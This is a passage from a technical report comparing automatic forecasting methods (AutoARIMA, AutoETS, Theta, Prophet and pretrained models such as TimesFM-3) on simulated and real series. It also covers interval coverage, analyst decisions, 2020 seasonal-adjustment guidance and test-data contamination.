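Short series also cause trouble when there is no seasonality. With 24 values, AutoARIMA's errors on the first three processes were 10 to 14% larger than those of a program given the true orders. On the AR(1) process, that program had a MASE of 1.35, compared with 1.49 for AutoARIMA and 1.65 for the naive forecast, so having to choose the orders removed almost half of AutoARIMA's possible advantage over the naive forecast.

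Even with the correct orders, the estimation failed to converge for 156 of the 200 series of 24 values from the seasonal ARIMA process.

Longer series do not make the choice stable. *Bayesian order identification of ARMA models with projection predictive inference* (2022) simulated 100 series of 500 values from each of several models. Auto.arima's chosen orders varied more from series to series than those of the paper's own method, and auto.arima found no seasonal component in the seasonal data. This may be because the data were stored without a seasonal period, which auto.arima needs in order to consider seasonal terms.

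### Drifting seasonal patterns

Theta did worse on the seasonal ARIMA process as the series grew longer, with its MASE rising from 1.94 at 48 values to 4.16 at 200. It estimates one fixed seasonal pattern from the whole history, but in this process the pattern drifts, so a longer history makes the estimate worse by adding mostly out-of-date values. If each month's seasonal value follows a random walk from year to year, the average of the last four years misses the current value by an error whose variance is about 0.9 times that of one year's drift. For a 16-year average, the variance is about 4.8 times that of one year's drift.

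This also worsened the average of the three methods, which had a higher overall error than AutoARIMA alone (1.66 against 1.53). The protocol's prediction was that the average would beat each of its members, as it often does in competitions. The median of the three forecasts was also worse than AutoARIMA, with an error of 1.71. A median cannot correct a mistake that two of the three methods share, and at 24 values, for instance, both AutoETS and Theta missed the seasonal pattern.

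### Optimisers that stop too early

AutoETS can follow a drifting seasonal pattern if its seasonal smoothing weight is high enough. On 96 values from the seasonal ARIMA process, R's ets function estimated a high weight and had a MASE of 1.04. StatsForecast's version estimated a weight near zero, which keeps the pattern almost fixed, and had a MASE of 2.41. Its fit had a much lower likelihood than R's fit of the same model, so the fault lay in the numerical search, which stopped at poor parameter values, and not in the selection rule.

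R-bloggers' *Comparing HoltWinters() and ets()* explains that the likelihood of these models has many local peaks, and that only much slower search methods reliably avoid stopping at one. The result can therefore depend on where the search starts. For monthly data, R starts with a seasonal weight of about 0.05, far from the high value needed here. When Riabenko got different models from the two packages for the airline series, a reply in Nixtla's support channel likewise said that StatsForecast should mirror R, but that differences in optimisation can change the model selected.

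Comparing two packages is a useful check, but their agreement doesn't guarantee a good forecast. On series of 48 values, both packages chose seasonal models nearly every time, and both had errors about 70% higher than the seasonal naive forecast's.

Automatic selection can also go wrong because the program calculates the likelihood incorrectly. A bug report for the Python package statsmodels describes ETS models with multiplicative errors whose forecasts explode. The code mishandled fitted values of zero or below and gave these models an unreasonably high likelihood, so automatic tools built on the package selected them. A plot of the forecasts would have exposed the error immediately.

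### Where automatic ARIMA did best

AutoARIMA was the most accurate method on the seasonal ARIMA process at every length of four or more years of monthly data, with errors 21 to 24% below TimesFM-3's. It also beat AutoETS on the seasonal ETS process at all four lengths, although R's ets function was slightly more accurate than R's auto.arima at 96 values.

AutoARIMA did this even though it usually didn't find the true model. On 48 values from the seasonal ARIMA process, it chose the correct orders for only 52 of the 200 series. For another 26, it replaced the seasonal autoregressive term with a moving-average one. Several sets of orders gave similar forecasts as long as the program took the seasonal difference.

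When Ebrahim and El-Kotory repeated the experiment with randomly drawn parameters, AutoARIMA kept its lead over TimesFM-3 on this process. Adding outliers to the data reduced the lead to 15% and 5% at two of the three longer lengths and removed it at the third.

### A jump in the level

In the level-break series, the level jumps by 20 after 70% of the history, while the ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 2. AutoARIMA and AutoETS gave good point forecasts because both can adjust to the new level, but their intervals were much too wide. For every classical method, intervals that should have contained 80% of outcomes contained 97% or more.

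A rough calculation for simple exponential smoothing on 96 values explains this. Without the jump, the best smoothing weight is about 0.22 and the one-step errors have a standard deviation of 2.3. The jump causes one huge error and several large ones while the level catches up. To shorten the catching up, the fitted weight rises to about 0.63, and the estimated standard deviation rises to 3.3. Both increases widen the intervals:

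| Steps ahead | 80% interval without the jump | 80% interval with the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.9 | ±4.2 |
| 12 | ±3.6 | ±9.8 |

The model fits a single jump as if the level often moved a long way, which makes its forecast intervals too wide. A company that set its safety stock from these intervals would hold far too much for years after one price change. A program that tests for level shifts, such as TRAMO, can give the jump its own coefficient and keep it out of the error variance. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide as the classical ones and contained 83 to 89% of outcomes.

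### Growth that levels off

The saturating series follow an S-shaped curve, like the sales of a product that gradually fills its market. After 96 values, the curve has risen by about 18 over the last 12 steps and will rise by only 8 over the next 12, so a method that extends the recent trend overshoots. AutoARIMA had a MASE of 1.33 on these series, 62% above Theta's 0.82. Relative to the best method, AutoARIMA did worse only on the series with just two seasonal cycles.

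AutoETS did no better (1.31), even though it can choose a damped trend. Near the top of the curve, each step's growth is about 92% of the previous step's, which a damping factor of 0.92 would match closely. But AutoETS estimates a single factor from the whole history, including the first half of the curve, where growth was speeding up, so its estimate probably damps too little.

Theta did well with 96 values because of where the series happened to end. Its trend has half the slope of a straight line fitted to the whole history. With 24 values, the series ended on the steep part of the curve, where this trend is too flat, and Theta's MASE was 3.18. The trend is too steep once the curve has flattened, and with 200 values Theta was the least accurate method.

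TimesFM-3 was always close to the best method on these series at the 12-step horizon, but it failed badly at longer ones. In a second experiment with a 48-step horizon, the longest series had already reached their plateau near 200 when the forecasts began. TimesFM-3 forecast a fall to 128 on average, with a MASE of 8.4, compared with 2.5 for AutoARIMA and 1.1 for the naive forecast.

### Mostly-zero demand

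For intermittent demand, which method looks best depends on the error measure. In these series, an order arrives in 30% of periods and averages 5 in size, so the mean demand is 1.5 and the median is zero. Always forecasting zero gives an average absolute error of $0.3 \times 5 = 1.5$. Forecasting the mean gives about 2.1, because it is wrong by 1.5 in every period without an order. The ranking reverses with squared errors, which average 8.7 for the zero forecast and 6.5 for the mean.

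The simulation results follow the same pattern. The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) is a version of the MASE based on squared errors, and the ranges cover the four lengths:

| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.67 to 0.72 | 0.79 to 0.83 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.68 to 0.78 | 0.77 to 0.81 |
| Average of past demand | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.69 to 0.74 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.70 to 0.77 |

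TimesFM-3 has a much better MASE than AutoARIMA, but forecasting zero every time beats both, even though a shop using that forecast would never order any stock. AutoARIMA's point forecasts are reasonable estimates of average demand, and methods designed for intermittent demand were hardly better.

AutoARIMA's prediction intervals are less useful, because they assume normal errors and include negative demand. Ebrahim and El-Kotory scored the methods on nine quantiles of future demand. Taking the quantiles directly from past demand gave a loss about 17% lower than AutoARIMA's. Demand in these series is independent from one period to the next, which favours such simple methods. These methods would do worse if orders came in clusters or if a spare part were going out of use.

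### Measured interval coverage

These are the shares of outcomes that fell inside the nominal 80% intervals, averaged over the four lengths:

| Process | AutoARIMA | AutoETS | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 78% | 85% | 82% |
| ARMA(1,1) | 77% | 87% | 82% |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift | 71% | 62% | 70% |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 76% | 66% | 85% |
| Seasonal ETS | 72% | 69% | 82% |
| Level break | 99% | 99% | 86% |
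| Saturating growth | 83% | 77% | 85% |
| Intermittent demand | 84% | 84% | 82% |
| AR(1) with GARCH errors | 76% | 83% | 81% |

AutoARIMA's overall average coverage of 79% is close to the nominal level only because wide intervals after a level break offset narrow ones elsewhere. Without the level-break series, the average is 77%. On the five processes that ARIMA describes completely or in the mean, coverage was between 71% and 78%, as expected from intervals that ignore uncertainty about the chosen model. Coverage was lowest on short series. It also fell as the horizon lengthened, from 76% in the first 12 steps of the 48-step experiment to 72% in the last 24.

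AutoETS did worst on the ARIMA process with drift. In that process, a shock eventually moves the series by $(1+0.3)/(1-0.5) = 2.6$ times its own size, but under simple exponential smoothing it can move the series by at most its own size. So whenever AutoETS chose a model without a trend, its intervals widened too slowly.

### From simulated series to real ones

Real series contain holidays, recording errors and regime changes that these simulations mostly leave out. Ebrahim and El-Kotory measured how closely their simulated series resembled 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, using features such as the strength of trend and seasonality. Series from the original nine processes resembled 48% of the M4 series, and those from the versions with random parameters resembled 76%.

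The problem with having only two seasonal cycles of data reappeared in a milder form when the M4 series were cut to their last 24 months. On the full series, AutoARIMA roughly tied with TimesFM-3, so its large advantage on seasonal data did not reappear.

They also tried to predict which of the two methods would do better on each M4 series from the results on its ten most similar simulated series. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.06, no better than making the same prediction for every series. A forecaster who knows that a product's sales are seasonal and trending therefore still has to test both methods on the product's own history to choose between them.

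## Decisions the software leaves to the analyst

An automatic program starts from a column of numbers and, in most cases, a seasonal period entered by the user. Someone has already chosen what quantity to forecast, at what level of detail, and which stretch of history to use. Later, someone has to turn the forecast into an order or a budget, and to notice when the model no longer fits. Software helps with most of these steps, but it often needs information that is not in the series.

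### What to forecast and in how much detail

The best method can depend on whether the analyst forecasts a total or the individual series within it. Field Nation, a marketplace where companies hire technicians for on-site work, forecasts each month by taking the figure for the same month last year and adjusting it for recent growth. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, compared this method with others on the company's monthly data. It ranked second of 19 on the market total, where no method was significantly better, but 23rd of 25 on 1,887 individual customers.

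The total typically changes by 7% of its average level in a month, and the median customer by 32%. Many methods forecast the smooth total well, but their accuracy differs on the irregular customers. Splitting the customers into only five groups dropped the company's method to between 12th and 14th of 19. On the M5 retail data, a similar method ranked first of seven for total sales and last for individual products in individual stores.

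A finance department setting a budget needs a forecast of the total, while a store ordering stock needs one for each product. The quantity to forecast also depends on the use. *Greykite* (Hosseini, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes how LinkedIn decides how many servers each of its services needs. The company forecasts peak traffic for each hour rather than the average, because the servers have to cope with the busiest minute.

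### How much history to keep

More data usually help, but Taylor and Letham (2017), in *Forecasting at Scale*, warn that a longer history can make forecasts worse when the model does not suit the older part. Suppose a series fluctuates around a fixed level with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the level jumped by $\delta$ twelve months ago. The average of the last 60 months misses the new level by $0.8\delta$ on average, because 48 of the 60 values are out of date. The average of the last 12 has no such bias but a larger random error. Its expected squared error is lower when

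$$0.64\,\delta^2 > \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{12}-\frac{1}{60}\right)$$

which holds for any jump larger than about a third of $\sigma$. For the level alone, it therefore pays to discard four-fifths of the data after quite a small change. But twelve months contain only one seasonal cycle, so the same cut would remove most of the evidence about the seasonal pattern.

Deleting a few strange months is less drastic, although some programs handle the gaps badly. According to CRAN's change log, R's ets function has accepted missing values only since version 9.0.0 of the forecast package. Before that, it used the longest unbroken stretch by default, so deleting one month from the middle of a ten-year series could discard half the record. The package can also find and replace outliers automatically. This helps if the outlier is a recording error but does harm if it is a sales peak that will recur at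 the next promotion, and the analyst may not be able to tell which it is from the data alone.

### The seasonal period and the scale

R can estimate a seasonal period from the data, but daily series often have two, weekly and yearly, and the seasonal terms of an ARIMA model allow only one. Taylor and Letham used four automatic methods to forecast the number of events that Facebook users created each day. The program auto.arima found no seasonality, while ets and the seasonal naive forecast captured only the weekly pattern. All four methods, including one that modeled both periods, overreacted to the dip around Christmas and New Year.

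Software can also choose a power transformation, but the user still has to decide whether the forecast, once converted back to the original scale, should be the median, which is R's default, or the mean. The choice matters when forecasts are added up. If forecast errors on the log scale have a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean is 13% above the median, and a company that adds up the medians for a hundred independent stores will forecast a total about 12% too low.

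### Holidays, events and outside variables

Calendar effects are the easiest outside information to supply, because the future calendar is known. Eurostat's *ESS guidelines on seasonal adjustment* note that the calendar repeats every 400 years and that the date of Easter can be calculated in advance. An extra Saturday in a month may raise retail sales. Orthodox Easter often falls on a different date from Western Easter, so each country needs its own calendar. X-13 can test for such effects automatically. Under the guidelines, staff should also check that each estimated effect has a plausible sign and size and an economic reason behind it.

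Greykite, LinkedIn's forecasting library, has a built-in holiday database, but the analyst has to enter the past and future dates of a company's promotions so that the program can estimate their effect from earlier occasions and apply it to later ones. If an event has never happened before, the program has no data from which to estimate its effect, so the analyst has to supply the size of the effect or adjust the finished forecast.

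The future values of most other variables are unknown. Suppose ice cream sales rise by 3 units for every degree, and the temperature varies around its seasonal average with a standard deviation of 4 degrees. All other influences on sales are independent of the weather and together have a standard deviation of 10 units.

| Temperature used in the forecast | Standard deviation of the sales error |
|---|---|
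| Actual temperature | 10.0 |
| Weather forecast with a typical error of 2 degrees | $\sqrt{10^2 + (3\times2)^2} = 11.7$ |
| Seasonal average only | $\sqrt{10^2 + (3\times4)^2} = 15.6$ |

A test on past data that uses the recorded temperatures will show an error of 10, which nobody could achieve in practice because future temperatures are unknown. Two months ahead, the weather forecast is no better than the seasonal average, so temperature adds nothing. Hosseini and colleagues recommend either forecasting the outside variable too or using only values old enough to be available. A model forecasting three months ahead, for example, would use the variable's value from at least three months before the forecast date.

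### Ordering stock when errors have different costs

Even a perfect description of future demand does not determine how much to order. A shop buys a seasonal product for 6, sells it for 10 and has to throw away whatever is left. Each unit too few loses a profit of 4, and each unit too many loses the 6 that it cost. Let $F(q)$ be the probability that demand is at most $q$. Ordering one more unit is worthwhile as long as the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, so the best order satisfies

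$$4\,[1-F(q)] = 6\,F(q), \qquad F(q) = \frac{4}{4+6} = 0.4$$

The shop should order the 40% quantile of demand, the quantity that demand has a 40% chance of not exceeding.

Suppose demand is equally likely to be 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 110, 130, 160 or 210 units. The mean is 100, and the 40% quantile is 70. The last column shows the results if a discounter buys the leftovers for 5 each.

| Order | Expected sales | Expected profit, no resale | Expected profit, resale at 5 |
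|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (40% quantile) | 64.0 | 220 | 250 |
| 85 (median) | 72.5 | 215 | 278 |
| 100 (mean) | 79.0 | 190 | 295 |
| 130 (80% quantile) | 89.0 | 110 | 315 |

Without resale, ordering the mean reduces the profit by 14%. With the discounter, a leftover unit costs only 1, so the formula gives $4/(4+1) = 0.8$, and the best order almost doubles to 130. Demand has not changed, and no forecasting program could detect the discounter's offer from the sales history.

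Most current software can supply the quantile on request. The 40% quantile is the lower end of a 20% prediction interval, which leaves out 40% on either side. TimesFM-3 returns nine quantiles, including this one, but its point forecast is the median, according to Ebrahim and El-Kotory. A shop that ordered the quantity given by the point forecast would lose a little profit without the discounter and much more with him.

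The costs also determine how to compare methods. The pinball loss for the 40% quantile weights each unit by which the forecast is too low by 0.4 and each unit by which it is too high by 0.6. Multiplied by 10, these weights are the shop's costs. The MASE weights both directions equally, so it favors forecasts of the median. Islam and Mohammed found that the method with the best point forecasts on Field Nation's data ranked only 11th of 25 for its prediction intervals. On the M5 data the two rankings were much closer, so testing the intervals separately may or may not change the choice of method.

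The records have to show demand, which can differ from sales. If the shop had never stocked more than 90 units, its records would show 90 on each of the four occasions when demand was higher. The 40% quantile would still be 70, but the 80% quantile would appear to be 90, and the shop would order far too little for the discounter's offer.

### Official statistics in 2020

Statistical offices remove the seasonal pattern from thousands of series so that readers can compare one month with the next. Eurostat's guidelines recommend a detailed manual review of the most important indicators at least once a year and accept automatic treatment as a second choice.

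In March 2020 lockdowns produced extreme values at the end of many of these series. Programs such as TRAMO and X-13 can detect an outlier automatically, but at the last data point they cannot determine which kind it is. Suppose an index that would have been 100 falls to 70 in March:

| Explanation | Outlier variable in March, April, May | April forecast | May forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unusual month | 1, 0, 0 | 100 | 100 |
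| A shock that fades | 1, 0.7, 0.49 | 79 | 85 |
| A lasting change in level | 1, 1, 1 | 70 | 70 |

Through March, the three variables are identical, with a value of 0 in every month before March and 1 in March. The three models therefore fit the data equally well, with the same likelihood and AIC. Until April's data start to distinguish them, the analyst has to choose using knowledge of the lockdown and its likely length.

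Ignoring the outlier would also have been a choice, and usually a bad one. The hand-built airline model, with moving-average coefficients of 0.402 and 0.557, treats about 60% of any error as a lasting change in level and adds 44% of it to the seasonal pattern for that month. An untreated fall of 30% in March would lower the forecasts for the next eleven months by 19%, and the forecast for the following March by 31%.

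In its *Guidance on time series treatment in the context of the COVID-19 crisis* (26 March 2020), Eurostat told staff to treat the crisis period at least as a single unusual value and to revise the outlier type as new data arrived. Staff who already expected a lasting effect could model a change in level from the start. Eurostat recommended combining statistical criteria with economic information, but called purely automatic detection "acceptable". It ruled out a seasonal outlier because that would imply a similar outbreak at the same time every year.

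The guidance also covered problems that outlier tests could not solve. Some offices had compiled their February figures during lockdown, with late or missing survey responses, so part of a fall could come from faulty data. The shock could deepen in the second quarter before it eased, a pattern that none of the three standard outlier types describes. In series close to zero, subtracting the seasonal pattern could produce meaningless negative values, and staff might have to change the method or use a shorter history. Eurostat told offices to warn users that revisions could continue for many quarters.

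National statistics offices had similar difficulties. New Zealand's office reported in *Update On COVID-19 And Seasonal Adjustment*, published by Scoop, that X-13 put too much of the June 2020 quarter's shock into the trend and the seasonal pattern. Staff marked the unusual values as outliers by hand to prevent large, misleading revisions to earlier figures. Whiting and Zhang, of the Australian Bureau of Statistics, warned that the bureau's standard algorithm also distorts the seasonal pattern after abrupt changes. Elliott, McLaren and Nikolova describe urgent changes to important monthly British series in *Rapid intervention for seasonal adjustment reviews in UK short term statistics*.

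Later research supports some intervention, though not necessarily in every series. In *COVID-19 and Seasonal Adjustment*, Abeln and Jacobs (2022) examined Dutch GDP and weekly US unemployment claims and concluded that X-13 required modifications. An earlier working paper, *COVID19 and Seasonal Adjustment*, found that the differences in the adjusted figures were generally small, but also that the crisis had raised US claims structurally, so treating the shock as purely temporary would have been wrong for that series.

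### Prophet

Most automatic programs leave the analyst little to adjust except technical settings. An analyst at Facebook might know that a product launch had changed the trend, but not which maximum ARIMA order to change in response. Taylor and Letham designed Prophet, which Facebook released as free software in 2017, so that such a person could correct the model directly. It fits a curve to the dates:

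$$y_t = g_t + s_t + h_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the trend, $s_t$ the seasonal pattern and $h_t$ the effect of holidays and other events. The trend is a line that can bend at many possible dates. A penalty on the bends removes most of them, and the forecast extends the last slope. Pairs of sine and cosine terms describe the seasonal patterns, usually ten pairs for the year and three for the week.

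The analyst can intervene in four places:

- enter the dates of known changes in the trend, such as product launches
- list past and future holidays, with the days around them that they affect
- loosen or tighten the penalties, which makes the trend or the seasonal pattern more or less flexible
- set a ceiling for growth, such as the number of people in a region with internet access

The choice of ceiling can change a forecast a great deal. Suppose a service has 800 users and is gaining 16 a month. On an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 1,000, it will have 978 users in two years, but with a ceiling of 2,000 it will have 1,195. Early in a product's life, the data may fit both curves about equally well, but the analyst may have a good estimate of the market's size.

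When it launched Prophet, Facebook (2017) said the default forecasts were often as accurate as those of skilled forecasters. In their published test, Taylor and Letham used only the series of Facebook events, on which Prophet had lower errors than the four automatic methods at every horizon. They had only anecdotal evidence that analysts' changes improved accuracy.

Later tests were less favourable. Hosseini and colleagues compared Prophet with an automatic seasonal ARIMA program and with Silverkite, the main algorithm in their own library. These are the average MASE values:

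| Data and horizon | Prophet | Automatic ARIMA | Silverkite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, 1 step | 2.05 | 1.18 | 0.74 |
| Hourly, 24 steps | 2.03 | 3.43 | 0.95 |
| Daily, 1 step | 1.53 | 1.36 | 0.94 |
| Daily, 7 steps | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.10 |
| Daily, 30 steps | 1.58 | 1.71 | 1.25 |
| Monthly, 1 step | 1.29 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Monthly, 12 steps | 1.29 | 0.72 | 0.58 |

Prophet's errors hardly depend on the horizon, because it makes little use of the latest values. If its curve is at 100 and the last observation was 120, its next forecast is still close to 100, whereas an AR(1) model with a mean of 100 and a coefficient of 0.7 would forecast 114. This makes Prophet less accurate one step ahead. At the longest horizons for hourly and daily data, where the latest value matters less, Prophet did better than automatic ARIMA.

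In *Orbit*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested Prophet on five collections of series, and it had the highest error on all of them. On the monthly M3 data, its sMAPE was 19.3%, against 15.0% for an ARIMA model with the same orders for every series. On Field Nation's customers, Prophet came last of 25 methods, behind even the seasonal naive forecast. In *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework* (2026), Prophet was significantly worse than ARIMA on a financial series but significantly better than all its competitors on a retail one.

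Two of these comparisons come from companies presenting their own alternatives to Prophet. More importantly, the large tests ran Prophet automatically, without an analyst to correct each series, so they are good evidence against using it unattended as a general-purpose forecaster, particularly at short horizons. Few studies have tested whether an analyst using Prophet's controls would beat a more accurate automatic program.

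### When to stop trusting a model

Nobody can inspect thousands of forecasts every month, so Taylor and Letham also automated the search for suspicious ones. Their system tests each model from a series of past starting dates, about 45 days apart for a 90-day horizon. It refers a series to an analyst in three situations:

- The model does much worse than simple benchmarks, which suggests the wrong kind of trend or seasonality.
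- All methods have large errors on the same date, which suggests an outlier.
- The error rises sharply from one starting date to the next, which suggests that the behaviour of the series has changed.

These are only suggestions, and a sharp rise in the error leaves the same question as in March 2020, whether the change will last.

Field Nation's system also replaces failing methods automatically. For each customer, it ranks the methods by their past errors, excludes those with too much bias or too few past forecasts, and averages the best three. Islam and Mohammed found that this reduced the error by 23.5% compared with always using the company's own method. That was 55% of the improvement the company would have gained by knowing the best single method in advance each time. Using one neural network, DeepAR, wherever it had enough data would have achieved 52% of that improvement, so most of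 the gain came from abandoning a weak method rather than choosing separately for each customer.

The system produces no forecast for customers with less than 13 months of history, which excludes more than half of the 5,779 customers in the data. For the others, its 95% intervals contained 92% of outcomes when demand was smooth, but only 74% when orders were infrequent. A planner who relies on those intervals needs separate coverage figures for each type of customer, because the overall figure of 86% is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

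## Models trained in advance and agents that run the whole workflow

Field Nation's system must test many methods on each customer's past data before choosing between them. Developers of pretrained forecasting models want to avoid this testing by training one neural network in advance on a huge collection of series. Google released one of the newest, TimesFM-3, on 31 August 2026. Jain and Sen (2026) describe its design in *TimesFM-3*, and Ebrahim and El-Kotory add details from the released files.

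### How TimesFM-3 produces a forecast

The program turns a history into a forecast in five steps:

1. Rescale the series, removing a straight line first if the trend is strong. With a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 20, a value of 240 becomes 2.
2. Cut the series into patches of 32 consecutive values and turn each patch into a list of 1,280 numbers. Eight years of monthly data make three patches.
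3. Add blank patches for the future periods.
4. Pass all the patches through 20 layers of the network, which combine information from different patches and fill in the blank ones.
5. Produce nine quantiles for each future period, from 10% to 90%, and convert them back to the original scale. An output of 1.5 becomes 230. The median is the point forecast.

The layers in step 4 rely on an operation called attention, which updates each patch's numbers with a weighted average of information from that patch and earlier ones. Patch $j$ contributes to patch $i$ with the weight

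$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is a score for how relevant patch $j$ is. Scores of 2, 0 and 1 give weights of 67%, 9% and 24%. Unlike the coefficients of an autoregression, these weights do not come from fitting the series. TimesFM-3 calculates the scores from the contents of the patches, with parameters that are the same for every series. It can therefore give a large weight to an earlier stretch that resembles the latest one, although nobody has entered a seasonal period.

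Every second attention layer works across series instead of across time, which lets the network use related series and known future events. In Jain and Sen's example, a shop supplies its past ice cream sales together with its past and planned promotions. The forecast rises by about 20% on each planned promotion day, in line with earlier promotions. Amazon's Chronos-2 also infers such relations from the history the user supplies, according to *A foundation model for multivariate time series forecasting*.

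Google trained TimesFM-3 on more than a trillion data points, including Wikipedia page views, Google search trends, artificial series and a public collection of time series. Training determined the network's 330 million parameters, which do not change when a user supplies a new series.

### The steps that disappear

| Step | Automatic ARIMA | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal period | The user enters it | Not needed |
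| Transformation | The user decides | Automatic rescaling |
| Differencing | Tests and a measure of seasonal strength | None |
| Orders | Search by AICc | None |
| Coefficients | Estimated from the series | Fixed in advance |
| Intervals | Formula based on the fitted model | Quantiles from the network, up to an 80% interval |
| Residual checks | Available | No fitted model to check |

Skipping the model search saves time. On 200 seasonal series of 96 values, Ebrahim and El-Kotory measured 2.4 seconds per series for AutoARIMA on one processor core and 0.05 seconds for TimesFM-3 on 12 threads. Even if all 12 threads were fully busy, TimesFM-3 used about a quarter as much processor time as AutoARIMA. AutoETS used less processor time than either, at 0.11 seconds on one core. Google's licence for the TimesFM-3 parameters excludes commercial use, so companies would need a separate licence or a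 model without that restriction, such as TimesFM-2.5 or Chronos-2.

An analyst can examine less in TimesFM-3 than in the hand-built airline model. A coefficient in the airline model has a direct meaning, such as the share of a shortfall that the model treats as temporary, but no single parameter of TimesFM-3 does. A user can still forecast from earlier dates and study the errors, but cannot trace a bad forecast to a wrong order of differencing or a missing seasonal term.

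*Dynamical Parameters* (2026) examined the internal values of three pretrained models, Time-MoE, TTM-R2 and Timer-XL, whose forecasts responded to a linear trend in the wrong direction. From those values, the researchers correctly identified 87 to 96% of the trending series. The models had therefore encoded the trend but did not use it properly, a kind of fault that has no counterpart in an ARIMA model. TimesFM-3 did not have this fault.

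*Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) argues that foundation models need closer scrutiny than custom-built ones because many users depend on the same few models. A fault in auto.arima can also affect many users, but they can see a faulty choice of orders, like the one in version 3.23, in the printed model.

### A thousand M4 series

On simulated series, TimesFM-3 was rarely far from the best method, while AutoARIMA was more accurate on seasonal series with at least four years of data. Ebrahim and El-Kotory also tested both on 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, using the official 18-month test period and the forecasts that contestants submitted in 2018. They then repeated the test with only the last 48 or 24 months of each series' history.

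| Method | OWA, full history | MASE, full history | MASE, 48 months | MASE, 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFORMA (second in M4) | 0.831 | 0.889 | – | – |
| Smyl's hybrid (M4 winner) | 0.848 | 0.907 | – | – |
| TiRex (pretrained) | 0.855 | 0.916 | 0.956 | 1.027 |
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 0.860 | 0.917 | 0.952 | 1.087 |
| TimesFM-3 (pretrained) | 0.862 | 0.929 | 0.961 | 1.046 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 0.868 | 0.929 | 0.955 | 1.096 |
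| AutoARIMA | 0.891 | 0.939 | 1.019 | 1.175 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.161 | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

The four best entries from 2018 beat every pretrained model. Those entries were designed and trained for the M4 data, whereas the pretrained models ran without any adjustment. TimesFM-3 and the classical average had the same MASE, and a rank test found no significant difference between either of them and the best method. AutoARIMA alone fell just outside that group. TimesFM-3's 80% intervals were slightly too narrow, containing 76% of outcomes, compared with 79% for the classical average.

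With only 24 months of data, TimesFM-3's error was 11% lower than AutoARIMA's and 5% lower than the classical average's. As in the simulations, two years of data were too few for the automatic programs, but a pretrained network has already learned from other series what seasonal patterns tend to look like. With four years of data, the classical average matched TimesFM-3.

### Test data in the training data

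The M4 outcomes have been public since 2018, so a network could have trained on them. The training data sources that Google has documented exclude the M4 monthly series, but Google has not described its artificial data in detail. The original Chronos models trained on the M4 monthly series without the last 18 months.

The problem affects most public tests. *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (Hyndman, 2026) cites a study by Meyer and colleagues of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained models. Only 6% of the datasets were absent from every model's training data. An overlap of 0.1% could change the percentage error by 8 to 29 points. The 6% figure overstates the problem for any single model, because a dataset counts as seen if even one of the 22 trained on it. But a fair comparison of all 22 could use only about 24 of the 401 datasets.

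Removing the test series from the training data does not fully solve this because, as Hyndman points out, different series respond to the same shocks. For example, one country's retail sales through 2020 contain information about the pandemic that no forecaster had in February 2020. Training a network on those sales could help it forecast another country's sales for that spring.

The safest test uses outcomes from after the training data ends. Ebrahim and El-Kotory took 101 monthly US economic series and forecast January 2025 to June 2026 from the preceding 20 years. AutoARIMA had the lowest average MASE, 0.540, followed by TiRex and the classical average at 0.556, while TimesFM-3 had 0.607. Much of TimesFM-3's gap came from a few bad forecasts that extended recent movements too far, such as the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates. On the median series the gap was smaller, 0.426 against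 0.411.

None of these differences was statistically significant. The series also share one economy and one 18-month period, so they provide much less evidence than 101 independent tests would. Still, the results show that TimesFM-3's small lead over AutoARIMA on the M4 data does not hold for every collection of real series. Hyndman, who wrote auto.arima, sees a real change in how organisations produce forecasts but no demonstrated general gain in accuracy.

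### How much data the classical methods need

Hyndman advises testing on one's own data. Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, tried to find out when a pretrained model is worth the trouble of running. They gave four conventional methods (seasonal naive, ETS, ARIMA and the decision-tree program XGBoost) between 2% and 100% of the training data from 30 datasets, and compared the best of them with the best of six pretrained models.

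The pretrained models were more accurate at every amount of training data on 16 datasets. On six others, a conventional method matched them using at most 5% of the data, and on the remaining eight it needed at least 20%. Despite its title, the study compares accuracy at different amounts of data and does not calculate financial costs.

The results depend strongly on how often the data were recorded. With all the training data, a conventional method was the most accurate on all five monthly datasets, while a pretrained model was the most accurate on seven of the eight hourly ones. This is partly because Jerome and Simon, to save time, fitted ETS and ARIMA to at most the latest 200 values and allowed no seasonal period longer than 24. With hourly data, 200 values cover just over eight days, so neither method could learn a weekly pattern. Jerome and Simon also averaged the series in each large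 collection into one, so the five monthly results come from only five series.

One proposed rule is to start with a pretrained model when a seasonal series has fewer than 700 training values. Ten of the datasets tested met this condition. On six of them, the conventional methods could not run when given less than a fifth of the history. With the full history, a conventional method was the most accurate on four of the ten. On a monthly series from the M3 competition, ARIMA's error (MASE) was 0.60, compared with 2.06 for the best pretrained model. A model chosen by this rule therefore needs to be compared with conventional methods again as data accumulate.

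Training the pretrained models further on the new data (fine-tuning) rarely helped. A method that updates only a small set of added parameters reduced the error by more than 5% on three datasets and increased it by more than 5% on 11. Jerome and Simon also tried to use features such as length and seasonality to predict when conventional methods would catch up. Their predictions were right for 40% of the datasets, compared with 53% for always guessing that the pretrained models would stay ahead. The study used older models than Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3, so the exact thresholds may have changed.

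### Business processes

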